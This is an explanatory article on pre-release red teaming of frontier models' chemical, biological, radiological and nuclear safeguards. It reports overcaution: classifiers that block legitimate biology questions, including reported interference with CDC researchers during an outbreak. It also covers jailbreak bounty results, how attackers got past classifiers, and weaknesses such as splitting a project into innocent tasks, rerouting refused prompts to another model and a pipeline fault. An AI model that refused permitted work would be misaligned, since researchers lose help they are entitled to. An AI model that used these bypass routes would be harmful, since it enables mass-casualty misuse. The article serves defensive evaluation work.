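# Red teaming the CBRN safeguards of frontier AI models and disclosing what is found before release

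## What is tested before release, and by whom

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, use it to test their safeguards against CBRN misuse, which means using a model to help make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A safeguard is anything that stops or detects such misuse, including training the model to refuse, real-time classifiers (separate programs that read a conversation and can cut an answer off), account bans, and limits on who may use the model. A red team, which may consist of people or automated attackers, tries to get past these safeguards before the model is released.

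*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines chemical weapons by a substance's toxic action on the body and biological weapons by their use of living organisms or toxins taken from them. Radiological weapons harm through radiation or contamination, and nuclear weapons through the energy of fission or fusion. The study, by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, considers only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, which excludes the poisoning of a single person.

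### Why biology comes first

Developers have spent most of their effort on biology. A nuclear weapon needs material that states guard closely, whereas much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon is ordinary medical science. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A model that refused to provide any of this information would be useless to many researchers.

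Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could not always tell weapons research from medical study and chose to block without waiting for certainty, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a case the company made public in September 2026, in which it blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic granted that such work can lead to better vaccines, but it was suspicious partly because the research was to take place at a military institute.

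The size of the possible harm matters too. People who work on these risks often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. An infectious agent could do more harm than sarin because it can spread from its first victims to others. The fear is that a capable model would make an attack easier for the next such group, but David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have reached no consensus on the level of risk.

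Testers can measure a model's hacking skill in a digital environment, where a jump is easy to see. In biology, they can test only parts of the problem. Jasper Götting of the research group SecureBio says that measuring a model's skill there usually takes slow and costly laboratory work. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND adds that no one can test biology end to end, because no one can let a participant build a bioweapon.

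### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

Developers divide testing before release into capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations. Suppose a virologist picks one hard laboratory step on the way to a dangerous virus. In a capability evaluation, she asks a version of the model without safeguards how to do the step and judges whether the answer would work. The developer learns from this what harmful help the model could give if nothing stopped it. In a safeguard evaluation, a red team takes the version that the public will get, which refuses the question, and looks for a way to make it answer. This shows the developer how much skill and time an outsider would need to get that help. Safety on this question depends on the safeguards only if the model can give a working answer, since a model that can't is harmless here even if its refusals are easy to bypass.

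If a virologist tested a model's knowledge by questioning the public version and it refused every question, she could not tell whether it lacked the knowledge or had been trained to refuse. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" models, which are trained to be useful but not to decline harmful requests. Such a model can also give the red team a baseline. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compared what attackers had extracted from a protected model with the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

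Early red teaming tested a model's capabilities and its safeguards together. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with its model, get around its refusals and assess its answers. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that covered the public version, so the exercise tested the model more than the product. The model sometimes gave expert-level answers, though infrequently in most of the areas studied. Anthropic thought the effect on a bad actor was probably small but growing, and expected real risk within two to three years if nobody acted. It did not publish the details, but it briefed governments and other laboratories and began to pilot a process for disclosing such findings among them.

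Red teams still work from an observation made in that project, that a person usually has to combine many accurate pieces of information to do harm. A single alarming paragraph is of little use, which affects what a red team should count as a success. A jailbreak is an input strategy that makes a protected model give help it is meant to refuse, and many jailbreaks work on one question but fail on the next. Sharma and colleagues looked for a more dangerous kind, which in effect gives its user a model without safeguards. They called it a universal jailbreak and defined it as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a given domain and leads the system to reveal highly detailed and specific harmful information.

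Each part of the definition reflects a limitation of non-expert attackers. They cannot check scientific claims themselves, so the jailbreak has to yield accurate answers reliably. Their projects have many steps, so it has to work on nearly all of their questions. General knowledge will not get them through a technical procedure, so the answers have to be specific. An expert attacker, however, may need help with only one or two steps, which a jailbreak that falls well short of universal could provide.

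The definition also leaves each study to set its own cut-off. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early protected model, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and set ten harmful CBRN questions. No attacker got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The best attackers got answers to six with similar detail to the unrestricted model's. This was a partial success for the attackers but not a universal jailbreak by the study's cut-off, and the early system held them to it by refusing far more than later versions did. One entry looked at first like a complete success, but it resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A safeguard evaluation therefore has to cover the whole deployed system, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of it.

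### What triggers the strongest safeguards

Strong safeguards slow a model down and block legitimate work, so developers tie them to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires more protection. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the relevant level, "High", in biology and chemistry when it could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied this level in July 2025, to its ChatGPT agent, as a precaution and without definite proof that the model could give such help.

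Anthropic uses two thresholds, which it explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document of test results released with the models on 1 September. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon, which is close to OpenAI's "High". A model at CB-2 could stand in for rare expert talent, which Anthropic takes to be the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. The company placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it came to the same view of that model, which shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models.

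Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's newest pair, released on 9 November, as one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards; biomedical research organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology requests blocked by Fable go to an older model, Opus 5. Biology blocks in early testing fell by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and safeguard evaluations are meant to check whether a developer can reduce blocking this much without weakening protection.

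Mythos 5.2 did not trigger CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the test results from its system card. Participants worked on research scenarios with the model for up to 16 hours. In one scenario, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in that time without it, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the results unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The question is fair, because if nobody sets that number beforehand, models can pass the threshold through a series of small improvements without any single release appearing to cross it.

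Thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.8* that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy also narrowed the threshold for novel weapons, from whether a model could significantly help people developing them to whether it could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. Thezvi calls this a weakening and doubts that a shortage of such specialists is the only barrier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A model can now give an expert much more help before the top level applies.

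### How much help the models give

Both "High" and CB-1 rest on a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. The most direct evidence comes from a randomized laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% reached the main outcome, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, which would be four people and five people if the groups were about equal in size.

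The trial therefore gives no sign that the models of its day made beginners competent at producing viruses, and it is a reason not to assume that a model with a high score on a biology exam can help someone make a weapon. It supports little more than that, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants were also novices, so the result does not show what a trained biologist would gain. The most important limitation is that the models dated from mid-2025. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says that models of that generation, such as Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, and that its newer models call for stricter rules.

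Gupta and colleagues instead tested how well people could plan an attack on paper. For chemistry, biology and radiology, they recruited people with at least one relevant college-level course but no completed degree; they set no minimum for nuclear participants. One group wrote an attack plan with only public tools on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Another group had only public tools throughout, and a third had the model from the start. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. This design let the researchers separate the model's help in drafting a plan from its help in improving one.

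The model's instructions sometimes earned expert-level ratings in all four fields, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. This result doesn't fit well with the industry's emphasis on biology. The study rated written plans under one set of criteria, and a plan that reads well may fail in practice. Still, the result suggests that the emphasis is based more on how bad a biological attack could be than on measurements of where models help most, and that a red team that tests only biology may miss risks in the other fields.

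### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff test the model first and have the most access. They can switch off safeguards one at a time, compare the protected model with the helpful-only one, and change the system the same day. But their employer wants to release the model, which is the main argument for also using outside testers.

The best-funded government tester is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name and listed the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons among the government's main concerns. It also made the defence ministry's science laboratory a partner, which gives AISI access to weapons expertise that few companies have in house. AISI's staff also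 attack safeguards directly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them working to overcome a chatbot's refusal to help with a bioweapon. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with their developers, and it can draw on expertise elsewhere in the US government.

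Outside government, the skills are more scattered. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, specialises in breaking safeguards. SecureBio, another non-profit, has the biological expertise to judge whether an extracted answer is correct and dangerous or only sounds so. The Irish Times lists SecureBio and Red Queen Bio among the outside evaluators that companies often use. A safeguard evaluation needs both skill in breaking safeguards and knowledge of the subject, and few people have both. In 2023 Anthropic thought that subject experts and language-model experts would have to spend more than 100 hours working together on a single domain. Contractors fill particular gaps, as Nemesys Insights did for Amazon's study. Companies also recruit attackers through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities under set terms. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has a $50,000 programme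 for vetted applicants who try to break its biological safeguards.

Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design all examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, but it is hard to tell from a list of testers what each one tested. METR, for example, is a non-profit best known for measuring how well models work on their own, and the METR findings that thezvi quotes are about automating AI research. To learn whether anyone outside Anthropic attacked the biological safeguards, a reader has to look for a specific statement about that.

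In October 2026 the British government announced another body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing, model credits and access to models. Google DeepMind and the life-sciences company Basecamp Research are partners. According to Hindustan Times, one of the Lab's two purposes is to ensure that AI helps nobody build a biological weapon. In the government's own description, printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the Lab's first work is earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The description does not mention attacking the safeguards of unreleased models, which remains AISI's job for now. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that AISI received a funding increase in the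 same announcement.

The work follows much the same cycle whoever takes part. The developer and the testers first agree on which kinds of help count as harmful, what access the red team gets and who may see the results. The red team then attacks the system, and specialists, or automated graders built on their judgement, grade what the attacks extracted. The team reports successful attacks to the developer in confidence, and the developer fixes what it can. The testers then repeat the old attacks to check the fixes and try new ones against the altered system. If any succeed, the developer makes further fixes and the testers try again. Finally, the developer must decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

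## How real-time safeguards work and where they fail

A request to a frontier model passes through several checks before, during and after the answer. Each check misses some harmful requests, so the design works only if the checks miss different ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their systems in enough detail to trace a request through them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers Sol, the most capable of three models, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. A 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues describes the first version of Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster one.

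### One request, layer by layer

A vaccine researcher might ask GPT-5.6 why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, and so might someone building a weapon. OpenAI lists this kind of troubleshooting among the help it restricts for ordinary users.

The model itself may refuse a dangerous request. OpenAI trains it on such requests, some from real traffic and some written for training, and adds borderline examples where earlier models refused too little or too much. When the company tested this layer alone, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of prompts in the most severe biology category, down from 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It avoided needlessly refusing 98.9% of benign biology prompts, up from 91.7%. The model is therefore much more useful to biologists but slightly less likely to respond safely to the most dangerous prompts, which is acceptable only if later layers catch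 what it lets through.

Refusal training does little against someone trying to get around it. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attacks from their bug bounty against several versions of a model. About 16% succeeded against a version without safety training, and 14% against a version with it. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% is low for an unprotected model, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so much that the answers often contained nothing harmful.

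An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. In Anthropic's first design, it was a separate language model that labelled the whole request as harmful or not. OpenAI uses two stages, starting with a fast classifier that checks only whether the conversation concerns a sensitive field, which for GPT-5.6 means biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner classifies the response using the company's list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. The virus question would certainly go to the safety reasoner, and so would many harmless questions from biology homework.

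If the model starts to answer, another kind of check can use its internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) to choose the next one. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to accompany harmful answers. On Sol and Terra, a classifier monitors the activations for these patterns and can pause the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms harm, the answer ends. Otherwise, the text resumes. Luna doesn't have this safeguard. OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each model because the patterns differ between models.

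The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm, p = σ(w·a + b). Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

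An output classifier reads the answer as it appears. Its task is harder than the input classifier's because it has to judge an unfinished answer. Anthropic's version estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the text once the estimate passes a set threshold. Stopping late lets the user read some harmful material, which the company cannot take back, but stopping early cuts off answers that would have turned out harmless. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Fable 5 hands a blocked request to a weaker model, it also shows the user a notice.

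The last layer applies to users rather than individual answers. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI's automated systems review it more deeply, and sometimes staff do too. The company can then monitor the account more closely, impose stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

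Anthropic also checks conversations after they happen. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers used for these checks can be more powerful than the real-time ones because no user is waiting for a response. The company also pays contractors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

### Training a classifier from a written list

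Constitutional Classifiers are named after their constitution, a plain-language document that lists what the classifier should block and what it should allow. Sharma and colleagues published an example on chemical weapons that forbids acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

The researchers produced their training data from this list by having a helpful-only model write and answer questions for every category. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples, combined them with known kinds of jailbreak, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added many ordinary, harmless conversations. They trained a language model on this data to distinguish harmful from harmless content.

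If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list of permitted and forbidden content and generate new training examples without waiting for real attackers to supply them. The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained on chemistry only in dangerous examples will learn to treat all chemistry as a warning sign.

A trained classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On one set of longer conversations, for example, they allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point. The classifier's effectiveness therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the company has decided its users will tolerate.

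### The 2025 study and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack their early system, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They paid out $95,000 in bounties. The results showed that classifiers could withstand long attack, but the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai site, too much for a product that a company could sell.

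The same study described a more practical version with a longer permitted list and smaller classifiers. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, it stopped 95% of jailbreaks, while the model's own refusals stopped 14%.

These results are weaker evidence than the bounty because no human red team had attacked this version. The 0.38% refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations. It also applies to a constitution limited to chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the broader CBRN constitution from the bounty, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

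Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons and published the results in its 2025 safeguards report. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four completed all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four worked for at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even a jailbreak that had worked on seven questions took at least three more hours to adapt to the eighth. The participants also knew from the grading whether an answer had passed, which a novice working alone would not know.

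On seven of the eight questions, the answers that passed were on average less detailed than an unrestricted model's. This may be due more to the contest than to the safeguards, since the attackers moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, so they might be easier to beat.

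### Why a cheap filter comes before a slower one

Harmful conversations are very rare, so they are hard to pick out even with an accurate classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a lightweight filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 9 or 10 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the developer blocked every flagged conversation, about 99% of the blocks would be mistakes.

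If a slower, more careful classifier then examines only the flagged conversations, and confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 9 harmful conversations and 10 harmless ones remain flagged. Nearly half of the blocks are now correct, and the slower classifier has read about 1,010 conversations instead of a million.

The second check can also miss harmful conversations, so the two stages together catch 0.95 × 0.95 of them, or about 90%. The example also assumes that the stages' mistakes are independent. If both stages misclassified vaccine research as weapons work, the second check would confirm far more than 1% of the false alarms.

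Real filters can flag much more traffic than the one in the example, because a flag only triggers a second check. In Anthropic's first two-stage system, the filter sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which allowed it to catch the vast majority of the attacks in the company's own test data. But the filter was a language model that read every conversation, and it used about 77% of the system's compute. Further savings had to come from a filter that needed less compute, such as a linear probe.

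OpenAI reports that the two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in a deliberately difficult biology test. The test combined borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from the company's investigators and invented examples. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate alongside this figure, so readers can't work out how many legitimate biologists the monitor blocks for each attacker it stops.

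### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

Anthropic kept testing its first design and found that the two classifiers could miss harmful exchanges. One read only the request and the other only the answer, and each half of some harmful exchanges looked harmless on its own. In the January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together. This made the system harder to bypass but increased its compute use by 50%. They then put a filter that uses little compute in front of the exchange classifier, and later replaced that filter with a probe.

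Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph. The researchers therefore changed the training to give most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

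In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). This combination did better than either part alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so a probe and a classifier are less likely than two classifiers to miss the same attack.

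Attackers tested each of the four systems with eight CBRN questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Running cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
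| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up three or four on average, but they would turn up one or none by chance about one time in nine. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests, and the four systems did not all guard the same model.

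Other results are consistent with the counts. Four attacks on the first design got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No attack did so against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

However, experts outside the bounty programme, who were stronger attackers than the bounty hunters, used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks of the version with the low-compute filter. Cunningham and colleagues do not name these experts, but they thank FAR.AI and the British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, for attacking versions of the system.

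The government evidence on OpenAI's safeguards concerns cybersecurity. AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI uses a common monitor design for cybersecurity and biology, so this result is a reason for caution about the biological safeguards too. It does not measure them directly, because the two domains use different policies and the monitor caught a much smaller share of high-risk cases in OpenAI's own cyber test (80.6%) than in its biology test.

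### Where the layers fail

A classifier can enforce the developer's policy perfectly and still let harmful content through if the policy does not cover it. Anthropic admitted in its 2025 report that its protection was weaker against routes to a CBRN weapon that it had not concentrated on. WDBO quoted the company as saying that the safeguards for its 2025 models were aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known biological weapons. Its recent models also restrict a wide range of dual-use research questions.

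A classifier's coverage is hard to measure because the most dangerous questions are not published. Before a release in 2025, Anthropic ran its classifiers on two public sets of questions, and they blocked 64.6% of one and 72.3% of the other. They also blocked every item from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything in the public sets, whose makers had left out the most hazardous material. The lower figures therefore don't prove that the classifiers miss dangerous questions, and the internal result shows only that they covered a scenario Anthropic had already thought of.

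The fast classifier in OpenAI's monitor looks for biology and chemistry, or for cybersecurity. As OpenAI describes the system, a conversation about radiological material would not reach the safety reasoner unless it also touched one of those subjects, leaving only refusal training and any other protections the company has. Yet radiological weapons were the only field in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift.

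Safeguards also fail when a classifier misreads content that the policy does cover. The exchange classifier dealt with one cause by reading the request and answer together. Unfamiliar language or formatting can also confuse a classifier, so Anthropic includes many variations in its training data. An attacker who hides the meaning of a conversation from a classifier often makes the task harder for the model too. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with two jailbreaks that had worked against the first design. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find one that reduces the model's performance even less.

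Harm can also build up over many turns, none of which is alarming alone. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Cisco researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article doesn't give the model versions or say whether the answers would have worked. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that defending against this is difficult because someone can divide a large project into dozens of tasks that each look innocent.

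Developers also rely on the length of such projects for protection. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help and to meet refusals or a ban along the way. Sharma and colleagues use a simple probability model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed help with all the steps of a ten-step project would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The researchers treat the steps as independent and equally difficult, and present the model only as an illustration. An expert who needs help with only one step would still have a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer.

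Spreading the work over several accounts or services makes it even harder to detect. The clearest examples come from the chikungunya case in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The researchers reached Claude through an outside platform, which, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model. Anthropic could refuse the request but could not control the other model's answer. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the same people tried to return through services that retain no data, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports. Without stored conversations, reviewers have much less evidence to examine.

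Several of these users were identified by how they had reached the model. Tom's Hardware describes another grant application, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, that raised no concern at first. Anthropic looked into it after noticing that the account came from a reseller. Account review can therefore catch people whom the real-time classifiers let through, but usually only after the model has given them some answers. It also depends on signs such as odd usernames and disguised locations, which a more careful attacker would avoid.

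Safeguards can also fail in the connections between layers. The software fault in the 2025 bounty was one such failure, and let through up to 128 tokens after a flag. An outage would be worse if the classifier stopped running and the model kept answering. Anthropic plans for such requests to produce an error, and in its report it treats a period in which they go through as worse than one in which a universal jailbreak is available. A developer may also offer the same model through an app, an API and another company's cloud, and a safeguard that works in one of these may be missing or out of date in another.

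### The cost of blocking too much

Lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks will stop more attackers but also more scientists. In the two-stage example, suppose the developer made the slower classifier stricter, so that it confirmed 99% of true alarms instead of 95%, and 10% of false ones instead of 1%. The system would catch 9.4 harmful conversations on average instead of 9, but it would also block about 100 harmless ones instead of 10. Whether catching 0.4 more harmful conversations justifies blocking about 90 more harmless ones depends on what an attacker could do with the answers, which nobody can reliably quantify.

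False refusals mostly affect people who work in the sensitive fields. The overall refusal rate of 0.05% is low because nearly all traffic has nothing to do with biology. In Anthropic's 2025 report, a classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of difficult but legitimate biology questions, and 21.5% after the company retrained it to stop new jailbreaks. That was an older system, but the probe in the newer one has the same tendency. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

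Over-refusal means blocking or refusing a legitimate request. In the best-known case, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal's investigation, does not say which model was involved, how long the problem lasted or whether it affected the response to the outbreak. Even so, biological safeguards are supposed to serve researchers like these, and delay during an outbreak could do harm.

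According to the same investigation, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on them. But refusing fewer questions can also let dangerous information through. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking it about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved in the conversations.

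Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a very broad biology classifier. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it developed a more precise one. After the launch, it rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, describing benign uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. In the intervening weeks, biologists had legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic could correct that by loosening the classifier, whereas it could not have taken back a dangerous answer.

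Both companies also make exceptions for users they have vetted. Through Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI gives approved organisations some of the dual-use help it denies to others, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Anthropic manually vets customers whose work requires a model without the real-time classifiers. These programmes let a developer keep a strict threshold for the public without shutting out all virologists, though a laboratory that first learns of the restriction during an outbreak may not have time to apply. Anyone who steals an exempt account's credentials can also avoid the classifiers, so Anthropic requires these customers to meet security standards and has contractors look for their access keys on the black market.

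## Preparing a test: threat model, access and handling rules

Before the first attack, the developer and the red team must agree on whom the safeguards should stop, what the testers will ask the model, how much of the system they may see, and where any dangerous answers will go. These choices affect the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that findings from expert red teams and human trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. People often act on such findings without knowing when a study's assumptions no longer hold.

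Two public documents cover most of the preparation. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards it plans to use, gather evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them later, and decide whether all of this is enough. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers misuse more broadly and has an appendix on chemical and biological weapons. Its guidelines are voluntary and unfinished. NIST published the second draft in January 2025, and *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described it as a draft in a March 2026 update.

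### Choosing an attacker and a claim

A threat model describes the attacker the safeguards should stop. NIST recommends writing down who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each one, and what harm would follow.

A developer might worry about a student who has taken a few university biology courses, works alone, and has $10,000 and six months. A red team imitating this non-expert should count an attack as successful only if it produces accurate answers to many questions. NIST also suggests considering a lone scientist with a doctorate, and an organised violent group with some money and perhaps a laboratory. The scientist might need only one answer, while the group could pay for hundreds of accounts and hire a skilled jailbreaker. Safeguards that stop the student could fail against the group, and a test built around the student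 would not reveal this.

Skill in biology is different from skill in getting past safeguards, and NIST assesses the two separately. A beginner in the laboratory may be very good with chatbots, or may copy a jailbreak someone else posted online. A red team that uses only clumsy attacks to represent a biology beginner will overestimate how well the safeguards work.

Gupta and colleagues show how precisely a team can define an attacker. They were measuring a model's capabilities, but the same method would work for safeguards. They set both a minimum and a maximum for participants' knowledge, because a participant who knew too much might succeed without the model. Courses in anatomy, nutrition or ecology did not count towards the minimum for biology, and the nuclear group excluded anyone who had completed more than two courses in nuclear science. Each participant also received a scenario that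 specified a fictional attacker's life history, path to radicalisation and motives, as well as the weapon and target.

The team can also use the threat model to decide which requests are worth testing. An AI model can more easily help with a technical obstacle, such as an experiment that keeps failing, than with an operational one, such as getting specialised equipment. NIST also advises developers to consider what the attacker could do without the model. Someone who can already buy a toxic industrial chemical from a legitimate supplier may gain little from a chatbot's advice on making it.

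A developer may decide that its safeguards are not meant to stop states, which have their own scientists and laboratories. It should then say so, because some users do have state connections, as the military institute in Anthropic's chikungunya case shows.

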